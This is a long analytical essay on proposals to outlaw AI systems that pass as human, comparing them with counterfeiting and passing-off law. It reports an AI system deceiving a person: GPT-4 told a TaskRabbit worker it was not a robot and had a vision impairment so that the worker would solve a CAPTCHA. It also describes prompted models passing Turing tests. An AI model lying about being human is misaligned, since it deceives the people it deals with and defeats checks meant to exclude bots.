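# Banning AI impersonation of humans: models from counterfeiting and passing-off law

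## The proposal to outlaw AI systems that pass as people

AI impersonation of humans occurs when someone mistakes an AI system for a human being. The system may be a chatbot on a dating site, a voice on the telephone or an account that argues about politics on social media, and it need not copy any particular person. Since about 2020, several writers have argued that governments should ban this, and most have compared a machine that passes as a person to a forged banknote that passes as money.

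Lawmakers have long dealt with fakes. Criminal law punishes people who forge banknotes and coins. English judges developed the civil wrong of passing off, which a trader commits by presenting goods as someone else's. Trade mark statutes deal with fake branded goods, and since 2018 several legislatures have required some bots to identify themselves. How much of this law a legislator could reuse depends on what advocates of a ban on AI impersonation want to stop, and they agree on that less than their shared terms suggest.

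### Dennett's argument

The best-known version of this proposal is *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, an essay the American philosopher Daniel Dennett published in The Atlantic in May 2023. Dennett wrote that trade depends on people trusting the money they accept, and that counterfeiters destroy this trust. For this reason, societies treated counterfeiting as a very serious crime from the outset, often punishing it with death. AI now lets anyone make what Dennett called "counterfeit people", systems that can pass as human online.

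The fakes succeed because people predict what a thing will do by supposing that it has beliefs and desires, a habit that Dennett had studied for decades and named the intentional stance. A chess player does this with an opponent, and most owners do it with a dog. Dennett thought that anything that seems to talk sensibly triggers the habit, and that even experts can hardly resist it.

Dennett expected the damage to go well beyond individual frauds. He thought trust would suffer enormously even if people taught one another reliable ways to expose the fakes. He also feared for democracy, which in his view rests on the informed consent of the governed. The powerful people and companies that own these systems could hold the public's attention, play on its fears and talk it into policies that left it open to more manipulation. Or people might stop paying attention. He called these systems "the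 most dangerous artifacts in human history" and said that, unlike nuclear bombs, they can reproduce.

The philosophy news site Daily Nous collected Dennett's legal proposals in *Dennett on AI*. He wanted governments to outlaw both the creation of counterfeit people and the "passing along" of them. He argued that AI companies should build a hidden mark into their output, modelled on the pattern that protects most of the world's banknotes, and that phone, computer and television makers should install software that detects the mark and interrupts the message with a warning. Anyone who disabled a mark, or passed on technology with the mark removed, would face "horrific penalties". Companies would be liable for any misuse of their products, and of the products of their products. The philosopher Eric Schliesser, who had commented on a draft, noted in *Counterfeit digital persons* (2023) that Dennett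 wanted this liability to be strict, so that nobody would have to prove that a company had meant harm or been careless.

A ban on making counterfeit people reaches much further than a ban on passing them along. A laboratory that trains a model able to chat like a person has arguably made a counterfeit person, even if every product that uses the model carries a clear label.

### Harari, Pasquale and Marcus

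The historian Yuval Noah Harari made Dennett's comparison at a United Nations conference in Geneva in July 2023, saying that fake people would do to society what fake money threatens to do to the financial system, as Mollman reported in *Tech execs should face '20 years in jail'* (2023). He proposed twenty years in jail for people who fake humans and for those who allow fake humans on their platforms "without taking effective countermeasures". Unlike Dennett, he did not want to ban creating such bots, only passing them off in public as real people. He said an AI doctor could be extremely helpful, provided that the patient knew it was an AI.

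Harari's *Why we should ban AI that pretends to be human* (2024) repeats the proposal and gives an example. During tests of OpenAI's GPT-4, the model contacted a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. The worker asked whether the customer was a robot. The model answered that it was not, and that a vision impairment made the images hard to see. The worker then solved the puzzle. The worker had done everything a careful person could do in a text chat and was still deceived.

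Frank Pasquale, an American law professor, had proposed a similar rule before either of them, though for a different reason. *The New Laws of Robotics*, an excerpt from his 2020 book, sets out four rules for the people who build robots, unlike Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which were for the robots themselves. The second rule is that robotic systems and AI should not counterfeit humanity. In a 2021 Brooklyn Law School interview, *Why we must democratize AI to invest in human prosperity*, Pasquale objected to research programmes that try to make people believe a machine has emotions and sensations. He considers this dishonest because he thinks feelings depend on having a body. Labelling a machine as a robot would not fully meet this objection, since a user can know that a companion is a machine and still come to believe that it is sad. Pasquale therefore thinks engineers should generally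 not build robots that look like people.

Pasquale's fourth rule would require every system to indicate who created, controls and owns it. He had told The Jakarta Post, in *New laws of robotics needed to tackle AI* (2019), that robots nobody can trace to a person or corporation would worsen the trouble society already has with corporations. Because the fourth rule concerns a system's source, it resembles trade mark law more than the law against counterfeit money.

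The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, took up Dennett's cause again in *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans* (2026). Dennett had sent him the manuscript the night before Marcus testified to the US Senate in May 2023. Marcus returned to the issue after learning that users could have OpenClaw, an AI agent program, phone people and pretend to be human. He wants Congress to ban presenting machine output as human and to stop chatbots from using the first person. He also wants a ban on deepfakes of living people's voices and images made without their express consent, with exceptions for cases such as obvious parody.

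The last item on that list, impersonation of a named person, is a different wrong because it copies a particular individual's face, voice or identity. Marcus blames a faked video of Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, for a fraud of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Such a video wrongs both the viewer and Carney, who could have given or refused consent. A chatbot that introduces itself as "Anna from customer service" copies no real person, so nobody's permission could make the introduction honest. The only people with a complaint are the customers who believed it, and perhaps the public at large. Harari makes the same distinction in a passage from *Nexus* that appears on Goodreads, and wants the law to cover both wrongs.

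The legal philosopher John Danaher suggests in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?* that Dennett may have become concerned about AI impersonation in general because a chatbot had imitated him. Two researchers had trained it on Dennett's writings. Experts on Dennett could tell its answers from his at a rate better than chance, but it sometimes fooled them.

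Copying a particular person is also a separate technical task. For *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system from ten years of one author's private messages and had that author's friends and colleagues question it. In 7 of 10 rounds, the questioners chose the system over a friend imitating the author, and in 13 of 20 they chose the real author over the system. With so few rounds, neither result differs significantly from chance, so the study doesn't establish how good such copies are.

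### Objections and replies

Danaher sets out Dennett's case as a syllogism: whatever risks destroying democracy or freedom should be unlawful, with severe punishment for those responsible; counterfeit people risk destroying both; therefore governments should outlaw them and punish their makers severely. The argument depends almost entirely on the second premise, which is a prediction. Dennett described a plausible way the harm could happen but did not measure it. Danaher's post on Philosophical Disquisitions notes that the prediction could fail if technical marks let people tell counterfeit people from real ones, if people prove more resilient than Dennett supposed, or if the same systems tutor and assist people in ways that leave them more capable. Dennett's argument requires the harmful uses to far outweigh the useful ones, and he did not show that they would.

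Harari's narrower ban answers the part of this objection that concerns useful systems. An AI tutor or doctor can do its job while labeled as AI, so a rule against passing as human preserves nearly all of the benefit. The rule would prohibit uses that work only while the other person does not know they are dealing with an AI, and a few of those are innocent. For example, researchers who test whether machines can pass as human have to let them try, with consenting volunteers, so a ban would need an exception for them.

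Danaher's second point is harder to answer. He doubts that the threat to freedom comes mainly from the person-like features of AI, since other kinds of AI can manipulate people too. This seems right, and it counts against Dennett's larger claims. It does not defeat the more modest argument that anyone who falsely believes they are dealing with a human has been deceived, whatever the consequences. Legislators regularly forbid particular deceptions without first showing that they threaten civilisation.

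Schliesser disputes the history, doubting that counterfeit money did society much harm. In his view, it harmed the sovereign, who paid salaries and collected taxes in coin and lost a source of power when others could make it. Fake coins sometimes helped commerce when gold and silver were short. He notes that the death penalty for forgery disappeared as sovereignty passed to parliaments and peoples in the nineteenth century. If he is right, the severity of the old penalties is poor evidence of how much counterfeiting threatened trust.

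Tim Worstall, commenting on Schliesser's post, supplied most of the reply to it. Some counterfeiters struck coins from cheaper metal, which destroyed confidence in the currency. Others used the right metal but struck the coins outside the royal mint, which cost the king his fee but cheated nobody who received them. An AI system that passes as human resembles the debased coin, because the person who accepts it gets something less than, or at least different from, what they took it for. Schliesser's history therefore undermines Dennett's account of why rulers hanged counterfeiters, but the case for a law against debased coin remains. Danaher also speculates that educated professionals fear counterfeit people because AI erodes their own advantages at work. He admits this is a guess about their motives, and even if it is right, it has no bearing on whether the ban is a good idea.

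Schliesser also worries that people who are afraid of deception may accept a surveillance society to avoid it. Mollman's report mentions an early example of the technology this would need. Worldcoin, a company co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, scans people's irises to certify that they are human. A ban on passing puts the burden on whoever runs the bot, whereas proof-of-humanity schemes put it on everybody else, so the ban looks like the gentler policy. The difference shrinks if lawmakers follow Harari and threaten platforms with jail for failing to keep fake people out, because a platform's easiest defence is to check every user's identity.

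Another objection is that the problem is not new. Fraudsters on dating sites already invent people, as a different commenter on Schliesser's post observed, and fraud is already a crime. Harari answers that societies never outlawed fake humans as such because nobody could make them. Danaher adds that powerful people have always been able to hire crowds to persuade others for them, but AI gives them more control and far greater scale.

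Philosophers raised a more technical objection, that Dennett was being inconsistent. He had long held that a system has beliefs if it is useful to treat it as having them, so readers of Daily Nous asked how he could call a convincing chatbot counterfeit. The best response in that discussion was that Dennett never equated being a person with having beliefs in this sense. Danaher agrees, and notes that a large number of artificial people under one company's control would be alarming even if each of them were fully a person. The puzzle hardly matters to a legislator, because a ban on passing as human depends on whether the speaker is a human being, which a court could decide without a theory of mind.

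Harari answers the free speech objection by saying that bots have no rights, so a ban violates nobody's. This overlooks the people and companies who write a bot's instructions and choose to publish its output, and who may well have speech rights even if the program has none. A better answer is that the ban would still let them express any opinion through the bot, and would only stop them from pretending that a human was speaking.

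### How often machines pass

The most careful evidence comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), in which two cognitive scientists ran the game Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator exchanges text messages with two hidden witnesses at once, one human and one machine, and both try to persuade the interrogator that they are the human. After five minutes, the interrogator must pick which one is human. If interrogators pick the machine half the time, they cannot distinguish it from a person under these conditions.

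Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, who played 1,023 games. The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, which the researchers included to check that the interrogators were paying attention. In some games, they had GPT-4.5 and LLaMa play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

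Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real human in 185 of 254 games, or 73%. The rate was 76% among the online workers and 69% among the students, well above chance in both groups. LLaMa with the persona was picked 56% of the time. Without the persona, the rate fell to 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for LLaMa. The rates for GPT-4o and ELIZA were 21% and 23%.

The 73% figure is the share of head-to-head contests in which GPT-4.5 seemed more human than an actual human did, not the share of people it would fool. The interrogators knew that one of their two correspondents was a machine, a warning that people on dating sites don't get. But they chatted with strangers for a few minutes and had little reason to care which one was the machine.

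Participants still could not reliably tell modern AI from humans when they had more time. Dolan's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (2026) reports a second experiment in which 205 new participants talked for fifteen minutes. They judged the newer GPT-5 to be human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. In a later study, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a language model passed a three-party test in Finnish, although only 36 people completed the experiment.

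At the start of 2026, AI systems were still worse at passing as human in speech than in text. Human judges in *Human or Machine?* (2026) classified spoken dialogues correctly about 73% of the time. Nine AI models given the same task averaged 45%, and the best scored 63%. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to enforce a ban with software that recognises machines by the way they talk, and it suggests why Dennett wanted marks added at the source.

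These experiments show that machines can pass as people, but establishing Dennett's prediction about trust and democracy would require a different kind of evidence.

### Crime, civil wrong and state of mind

Dennett's proposal combines criminal and civil law. The state prosecutes crimes, must prove guilt to a high standard, and can punish offenders with fines or prison. In a civil case, the injured party sues for compensation or for an order to stop, and usually needs to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. Some statutes mix the two by letting a public agency seek money penalties in a civil court, or by giving the injured person a right to sue alongside the state, called a private right of action.

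Most serious crimes have a mental element, meaning something that the accused must have known or intended. Suppose that a shop puts a chatbot named Anna on its website. The owner may have instructed Anna to deny being a machine. Or the owner may have picked a friendly name and never thought about what customers would believe. Or Anna may have started claiming to be human without any instruction, because of how the company that built the underlying model had trained it. A law that requires intent to deceive catches only the first owner. A law against carelessness probably catches the second as well. Under strict liability, which needs no proof of intent, knowledge or carelessness, the customer's false belief is enough in all three cases, and the remaining issue is whether the shop or the model's builder should pay. (Regulators often call the builder the provider and the shop the deployer.)

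Strict liability is already common for defective products, as Schliesser points out, but there it usually leads to compensation. Courts in many countries are reluctant to imprison people who did not know they were doing wrong. Harari's twenty-year prison terms and Dennett's strict liability are therefore hard to combine in a single offence, though a statute could apply them to different people.

In Jones and Bergen's experiments, the machines passed reliably only when somebody had written them a character to play, and even the versions without a persona had instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. Bergen told UC San Diego, in *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that the models can appear human but are less able to work out how to do so. If that is generally true, a prosecutor could often find proof of intent in the written instructions. But those instructions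 are on the deployer's computers, where the deceived person cannot see them, and newer models may need less instruction.

### Five questions for any ban

Anyone who drafts a law against fakes, whether of coins, handbags or people, has to settle five matters.

1. *What must resemble what?* A forged note has to look like a particular genuine note. There is no standard human being to hold a chatbot against, so a drafter has to choose between surface features, such as a human name or the word "I", and the overall impression that a person is speaking. Marcus's ban on the first person takes the surface approach, and would apply even to a chatbot that nobody mistakes for a human.

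2. *What state of mind must the accused have had?* The options run from intent to deceive, through carelessness, to none at all.

3. *Whose belief counts?* It could be the belief of the person who was actually deceived, or that of an ordinary sensible member of the public, which lawyers call a reasonable-person test. Jones and Bergen found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently made interrogators more accurate, so the sensible person may do no better than anyone else.

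4. *Does a notice cure the deception?* For Harari it does, and for Pasquale it mostly does not. Those who accept notices still have to decide how prominent a notice must be, and whether one at the start of a conversation protects a bot that later claims to be human.

5. *Who enforces the rule?* Police, a regulator, a platform, a competitor or the deceived person could each have the job. The deceived person has the strongest grievance and is badly placed to pursue it, because someone who still believes that Anna is human has no reason to complain.

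## Counterfeit money: resemblance, intent and control of the tools

Dennett took his comparison from the law on forged money. The main American offences are in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, and the British ones are in Part II of the *Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981*. Both countries make the early stages of counterfeiting crimes in themselves, so police can arrest a forger who has not yet spent any notes.

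### The offences

| Conduct | United States (Title 18) | United Kingdom (1981 Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Making a fake | s. 471: intent to defraud, up to 20 years | s. 14: up to 10 years with intent that someone pass it as genuine, up to 2 years without that intent |
| Passing a fake | s. 472: intent to defraud, up to 20 years | s. 15: up to 10 years for knowingly passing it as genuine, up to 2 years for knowingly handing it over without authority or excuse |
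| Possessing a fake | s. 472: intent to defraud, up to 20 years | s. 16: up to 10 years with intent to pass it, up to 2 years without |
| Holding equipment | ss. 474 and 474A: class B felony, some parts without proof of intent | s. 17: up to 10 years with intent to forge, up to 2 years without |
| Copying a note for any purpose | s. 474: class B felony, no proof of intent, exceptions in s. 504 | s. 18: fine only, no proof of intent |
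| Promotions that look like money | s. 475: fine only | s. 19 (imitation coins): fine only |

Lawyers use the term "uttering" for passing or offering a fake note as genuine. Someone who receives a fake in change commits an offence by spending it only if they know it is fake. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, a consortium of central banks, explains in *Banknotes & Counterfeit Deterrence* that the temptation to spend a known fake is strong because nobody reimburses people who accept fakes.

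The equipment offences apply even earlier. Since 2001, the American offences have covered digital images as well as printing plates, if the person who scans, stores or sends the image intends to defraud. Section 474A of the U.S. Code makes it a felony to possess, without the Treasury's authority, paper like that of real dollars or a copy of a security feature such as a watermark or thread.

Under the British Act, possessing a general-purpose tool such as a colour printer is an offence only if the owner intends to forge notes with it and have them passed as genuine. Possessing a device specially designed or adapted for forging notes is an offence even without that intent, if the holder knows what it is and has no lawful authority or excuse. For coins, the Act goes further and bans any implement that the holder knows can make an object look like a protected coin.

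### How good a fake has to be

In *United States v. Weber* (1913), prosecutors accused a man of possessing two state bank notes, pasted back to back to look like a Treasury note, with intent to use them. The federal district court in Washington State held that it was enough if a fake would deceive "an honest, sensible, and unsuspecting person of ordinary observation and care" who was dealing with someone they supposed to be honest. It did not have to fool "experts, bank officers, or cautious men". The judge left the jury to decide whether the pasted notes met that standard.

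Later courts adopted this as the general test for counterfeit money, and it sometimes frees people who plainly meant to cheat. Charles Smith ran a confidence trick in which he sold a machine that supposedly made money. He had two slips of paper with a faint, backwards image of a ten-dollar bill. In *United States v. Smith* (1963), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit ordered his acquittal because the slips were "too crude to mislead". The judges did not need to consider his intent, since the slips did not resemble real money closely enough to be counterfeits.

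Unfinished notes can still count as counterfeits. In *United States v. George Moran* (1972), the notes were still in uncut sheets of six, and the First Circuit thought cutting them apart was too trivial a step to matter. The next year, in *United States v. Chodor* (1973), the same court held that the trial judge had rightly let the jury decide whether $133,000 in uncut notes, which lacked two serial numbers and the Treasury seal, sufficiently resembled real money. Courts have judged printing plates similarly, by whether they could produce a note that would pass as genuine. The Eighth Circuit explained in *Minnella v. United States* that otherwise only a perfect copy would qualify.

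Under the British definition, a thing is a counterfeit if it resembles a note so closely that it is "reasonably capable of passing for" one, even if the likeness is only on one side. American courts have been stricter about one-sided copies. In *United States v. Johnson*, the Ninth Circuit found that two copied bills, which a magazine salesman had accepted, met the *Weber* test. But it held that a photocopy of only one side of a note was not a counterfeit, according to Lexplug's brief, *United States v. Robert Arley Johnson*.

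Both countries judge the note itself, whether or not it deceived anyone. In an older American case, someone passed a Confederate note at night to a man the prosecution described as ignorant. The text on the note made it payable two years after a peace treaty between the Confederacy and the United States. Judge Hallett ruled that it was not a counterfeit, although the man had accepted it. Conversely, a forger can be guilty of making a good fake that nobody else has seen.

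### Intent and punishment

In British law, the maximum sentence for making counterfeit money depends on the maker's intent. Making a counterfeit intending that someone pass it as genuine carries up to ten years in prison, while making one without lawful authority or excuse carries up to two. According to Hansard (1981), Patrick Mayhew, the minister handling the bill, told the House of Commons that the two offences should be identical apart from the mental element. He was asking members to correct a drafting error that would have made the lesser offence apply to making real coins.

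Section 18 creates a less serious offence than both of these. It bans reproducing any part of a British banknote, on any material and at any size, without the issuer's written consent. The purpose is irrelevant, so the ban covers a teacher's worksheet as well as a forger's trial run, but the only penalty is a fine. Company directors can also be personally guilty of this offence if it happened through their neglect, whereas for the more serious offences they must have had some knowledge or intent themselves.

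The American scale of penalties is less orderly. Under the last paragraph of section 474(a), anyone who prints or photographs a likeness of US currency without permission commits a class B felony, whatever their reason. The maximum sentence is 25 years in prison, compared with 20 for forging money with intent to defraud. Congress kept the ban tolerable by writing exceptions to it, whereas Parliament relied on a light penalty. Congress chose a light penalty for business cards and advertisements that look like money, and the U.S. Department of Justice's manual entry *Counterfeiting* warns prosecutors not to confuse that offence with counterfeiting.

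### Lawful copies and *Regan v. Time*

Congress first banned pictures of American money during the Civil War. For almost a century the statute had no exceptions, and the Treasury gave permission case by case. In 1958 Congress wrote this practice into section 504, which allowed illustrations in books and periodicals for "philatelic, numismatic, educational, historical, or newsworthy purposes". The pictures had to be in black and white and either less than three-quarters or more than one and a half times the size of a real bill, and the printer had to destroy the plates afterwards.

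In February 1981 the cover of Sports Illustrated carried a colour photograph of $100 bills pouring into a basketball hoop. A Secret Service agent told the publisher, Time, that this was illegal and that the Service would have to seize the plates. Time sued, and the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Regan v. Time* (1984).

Eight of the nine justices held that the purpose condition violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. To decide whether a picture is newsworthy or educational, an official has to judge its message, and the government may not allow one picture and forbid another because of their messages. But five justices upheld the limits on size and colour. An official can check those by measuring and looking at the picture, and a publisher can obey them and still express any opinion.

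Justice White's opinion, which three of the other four joined, also explained the purpose of the limits. The size rule ensured that illustrations could not "deceive the unwary and inattentive". Time objected that the colour rule covered pictures that could not fool anybody. White replied that the rule also restricted access to forgers' tools, because colour printing needs several negatives and plates, which a forger could borrow or claim to have for a legitimate printing job. He added that the rule did not have to be the least restrictive one available. Justice Brennan, in dissent, thought that it added little to the other counterfeiting laws and suppressed a good deal of harmless expression.

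Congress has since removed the list of purposes from section 504, and in 1996 the U.S. Secret Service issued a rule that allowed colour. A colour picture is now lawful if it meets the same size limits and shows only one side of the note, and if the maker deletes or destroys the files and plates after their final use, according to the U.S. Currency Education Program's *Currency Image Use*.

The Bank of England gives a general consent on similar terms in *Using images of banknotes*. Physical copies must be one-sided and at least 25% larger or smaller than the real note. They must also be on a clearly different material, show less than half of one side, or carry the word SPECIMEN in a prescribed size and position, unless the note appears at a steep slant. The Bank forbids novelty notes with a celebrity's face because people have accepted some of them as genuine. It also forbids copies in an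 "offensive or inappropriate context", a condition that courts in the United States would probably strike down after *Regan*.

Labelling a copied banknote as a prop is weak protection against its use as money. The Bank of England warns in *Counterfeit banknotes* that printing "Movie" or "Prop" on a copy does not make it lawful. Germany's Bundesbank reports in *Loss arising from counterfeits falls significantly* that some of the fakes it identified in payments in 2025 had "MovieMoney" or "Prop copy" printed on them and imitated none of the security features, yet people had accepted them.

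### Marks in the note and blocks in the software

Central banks also try to prevent people from copying notes. Many banknotes carry the EURion constellation, a pattern of five circles, each a millimetre wide, which Markus Kuhn of Cambridge University described in *The EURion Constellation* (2002). Colour photocopiers detect the pattern and do not copy anything that contains it.

Image-editing programs use a different method, a detection system that stops computers from capturing or reproducing protected notes. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group commissioned the system and in 2004 was supplying the code to software makers free of charge under confidentiality agreements, as Route Fifty reported in *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004). Adobe's *Photoshop and CDS* confirms that Photoshop includes the system and will not open detailed images of banknotes. In *CDS*,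 the central banks' group stresses that the system does not track users and is only one of several layers of protection.

Manufacturers adopted the system voluntarily, and it inconvenienced few customers, since hardly any need to copy money. It sometimes obstructs lawful work. Robert Ripps, in *Photoshop refuses to open an image that shows money in it*, complained that the 2026 version blocked far more than the law required. The system can also be evaded. Steven Murdoch's *Software detection of banknote images* (2006), another Cambridge study, showed that some minor changes to an image prevented recognition.

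### How rare counterfeits are

The Bank of England took about 200,000 counterfeit notes out of circulation in 2025, with a face value of £4 million. Fewer than one note in 24,390 was fake. The British retail association Bira (2026) reported that the number of counterfeits removed had doubled from 99,000 in 2024, the lowest in more than thirty years. In the euro area, the European Central Bank counted 444,000 fakes in 2025, or 14 for every million genuine notes, 20% fewer than in 2024 (*Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025*, 2026).

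These rates leave out the fakes that police seize before anyone spends them, though some central banks publish those figures separately. In 2019, bulk seizures of fake Bank of England notes came to 536,000, while 453,000 fakes reached circulation, according to Currency News' *PPM Gives False Sense of Security About Counterfeiting*. Police can act at that stage because making and possessing fakes are offences.

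Still, criminal law doesn't explain all of the decline in counterfeiting since 2019, which the Bank of England attributes to polymer notes, the withdrawal of paper ones, police work and the shift to electronic payment. The Bank finds most fakes when the cash industry sorts used notes and machines check them. American prosecutions are few. TRAC, a research centre that compiles federal court data, counted 15 prosecutions and 23 convictions under section 472 in fiscal year 2026, up to May.

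### A voice agent that phones a bank's customers

Suppose a bank uses an AI voice agent to phone customers about suspicious payments. The agent has a natural voice, calls itself Claire from the fraud team, and does not mention that it is a machine. Suppose a gang also uses the same software to phone the same customers and ask for their passwords.

Placing the call corresponds to uttering. Setting Claire up and keeping it ready corresponds to possession, and selling Claire to people who will pass it off as human resembles the American offence of dealing in counterfeits. It is less obvious what corresponds to making. The voice model is more like a printer, which can print forged notes or birthday cards, although Dennett would have counted the model as a counterfeit person. Claire corresponds to the forged note because it has a name, a job and a script.

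Applied to AI, the British rules on equipment for counterfeiting notes would not cover the builder of a general voice model unless the builder intended it to be used for deception. Having a kit specially designed to pass as a human bank employee would be unlawful without an excuse. The rule on coins, which requires only knowledge that a tool can produce a resemblance, would cover every company that makes a good synthetic voice. A drafter who wants to ban deception without banning the technology should copy the rule on notes.

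The *Weber* test suits phone calls well. A customer who answers the phone is unsuspecting and assumes that her bank is honest, and the test does not require her to have an expert's ear. A flat, robotic voice would not meet the test, just as Smith's backwards banknotes did not. Nor would a poor imitation that fools only a very confused customer, as the Confederate note did. This is a real gap because fraudsters look for such people. A drafter could close it by adding an offence for callers who deliberately target them.

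The American and British formulas give different answers on intent. The gang is guilty under both. Under the American formula, which requires intent to defraud, the bank is probably innocent, because Claire is telling the truth about the payment and isn't trying to take anything. The British formula requires only an intention that the customer accept the fake as genuine, so the bank is guilty if it chose the name and voice to make the customer think a person was calling. With banknotes the choice of formula rarely matters, since anyone who passes a fake as genuine gets something for it. With Claire it determines whether the bank is guilty, so a legislator who agrees with Harari that passing as human is wrong in itself needs the British wording.

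The less serious British counterfeiting offences can also be adapted to AI impersonation. A bank that knew customers were taking Claire for a person, and had no good excuse, would commit a lesser offence even if it never meant to deceive them. A caller that left out a required sign would be fined, whatever the purpose of the call.

It is harder to decide what that sign should be. A sentence at the start of a call is like the words on prop money, because a customer can miss it or forget it. A voice that sounds artificial throughout would be closer to the size rule, since an oversized banknote always stays oversized. *Regan* suggests that a US rule should regulate the manner of the call, without exemptions for "educational" or "newsworthy" voices that officials would have to judge. But the case doesn't settle whether a state may require a disclosure, because the size limit restricted how Time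 printed a picture and did not oblige Time to tell its readers anything.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Copy-blocking works because genuine banknotes carry the mark. A faithful copy of a banknote includes the EURion circles, and leaving them out makes the fake worse. Dennett's plan marks the fake instead, so removing the mark makes a fake person more convincing. Marking the genuine article would mean giving people a credential to prove they are human, which raises its own problems.

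Money also has an issuer. The Bank of England can redesign its notes, consent to copies, supply a real note for comparison and check notes returned from shops. Scottish notes are a partial exception, because a small number of commercial banks issue them. Their counterfeit rate was about 376 per million in 2024, according to UK Finance's *Counterfeit notes*. That is well above the English figure for 2025, but it doesn't show that having several issuers was the cause. Nobody issues human voices, and no authority could consent to an imitation of humanity in general. A jury could manage without a genuine specimen, because the *Weber* test depends on an ordinary person's impression. The lack of an issuer would hinder enforcement more, because phone calls don't pass through a sorting centre where a machine checks each one.

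The possession offences rest on the assumption that almost nobody has an honest reason to hold a counterfeit. In *Chodor* the court held that the prosecution did not have to prove that the defendant lacked the Treasury's permission, and that he had to show he had it. That burden is fair to a man with suitcases full of counterfeit ten-dollar bills, but it would be unfair to an audiobook company or to someone who has lost the ability to speak and uses a synthetic voice. Because human-sounding machines have so many good uses, a ban should concentrate on uttering and treat possession as a crime only with proof that the holder meant to deceive.

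The harm also differs. A counterfeit note always costs its last holder its face value, so the currency offences contain no way of measuring a loss that varies from victim to victim. A customer whom Claire warned about a stolen card received the same warning a human would have given. She may have confided something she would only tell a person, or relied on a reassurance she would have doubted from a machine, but any loss depends on what she did because she thought Claire was human.

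## Passing off: misrepresentation judged by its effect on customers

Passing off depends on what customers are likely to believe, whereas a forger who prints a convincing banknote has committed a crime even if the note stays hidden in a drawer. Judges developed the law of passing off over about four centuries, and competing traders bring the claims.

### The plastic lemon

The leading modern case is *Reckitt and Coleman Properties Ltd v Borden Inc*, known as the Jif Lemon case, which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided in 1990. Lord Oliver said that a claimant must prove goodwill, misrepresentation and damage. Goodwill is whatever brings customers to a business. Buyers must associate the claimant's name, label or packaging specifically with its goods, though they need not know who the claimant is. The misrepresentation, "whether or not intentional", must lead or be likely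 to lead the public to take the defendant's goods for the claimant's. The damage, actual or probable, must result from that mistaken belief.

Tanner De Witt's *Passing Off* (2015) gives the facts. Jif lemon juice had come in a plastic lemon since 1956. The American company Borden had sold its ReaLemon juice in bottles in Britain since 1975, and by the end of 1980 it had a quarter of the market. In the mid-1980s Borden moved to sell ReaLemon in a plastic lemon, as it already did in the United States, and Jif's maker, Reckitt & Colman, sued.

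Jif was the only lemon-sized squeezy pack in British shops, so shoppers had come to treat the shape as the brand. A rival who used the shape was in effect telling them that his juice was Jif. Survey evidence suggested that a shopper who saw Jif and Borden's ReaLemon side by side would probably pick up ReaLemon thinking it was Jif, and Reckitt, which made Jif, would lose the sale. The Lords upheld a permanent injunction forbidding Borden to market the lemons.

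Borden's packs carried its own brand name, but the Lords accepted that shoppers went by the shape more than the label, as a Law Society Gazette report noted that February. It was no defence that more literate or careful shoppers would have noticed the difference. According to Casemine's *Reckitt and Colman Products Ltd v. Borden Inc & Ors*, Borden objected that the claim would give Reckitt a monopoly of plastic lemons. The same summary says the injunction covered lookalike containers only if the seller failed to make clear to the final buyer that the juice was not Jif. A ban on AI impersonation could similarly let companies keep selling natural-sounding voices and forbid only using them in a way likely to deceive.

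Judges applying the *Weber* test for forged banknotes imagine one sensible, unsuspecting person. In passing-off cases, they consider the real buyers of a particular product, including those who never read labels, and expect evidence of what those buyers think.

### Deception without intent

Lord Halsbury traced the action for passing off back to the reign of Elizabeth I, when a clothier sued a rival for putting his mark on badly made cloth "on purpose to deceive him". By 1915 the purpose no longer mattered, and Lord Parker held that a defendant need only have made the false representation, "whether fraudulently or otherwise". Aldous (1998) quotes both men in the Court of Appeal judgment *British Telecommunications Plc & Ors v One In A Million Ltd*. In the older cases, courts often asked whether packaging was "calculated to deceive", which in this branch of law means likely to deceive.

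Innocence still affects the money. Lord Parker said that a court might limit an innocent defendant's liability for profits to those made after he learned the truth. Judged by effect, the three shop owners whose chatbot Anna passed as human, whether by instruction, through carelessness or unprompted, have all made the same misrepresentation and must all stop, but the third might keep the profits from before anyone told him. A statute could copy this arrangement, with an order to stop for everybody and penalties that start when the operator knows. (Liability under Maine's chatbot law also turns on whether a bot may mislead consumers and not on intent.)

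Proof of intent remains useful as evidence that customers will be deceived. The trial judge in the *One in a Million* litigation, Jonathan Sumption, reasoned that when a name is valuable only because it resembles someone else's, judges can usually infer that people will be fooled, since the defendant had no other reason to pick it. A court could draw the same inference about a company that gives its chatbot a surname, a photograph and a home town.

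### Names that a whole trade shares

Unlike Jif, which belonged to one company, advocaat, a Dutch drink of eggs and spirits, had several makers, and none of them owned the name. Keeling, an English company, sold an "Old English Advocaat" made from dried eggs and Cyprus sherry. It was taxed less, so Keeling could undercut genuine advocaat. No buyer thought it came from Warnink, the leading Dutch maker, so Warnink had no claim on the ordinary test. In *Erven Warnink Besloten Vennootschap v J Townend and Sons (Hull) Limited* (1979), the House of Lords found for Warnink anyway, because Keeling had sold customers who wanted advocaat something else under that name, and the traders who had built up a business in genuine advocaat in England shared the goodwill in the word. Lawyers call this extended passing off.

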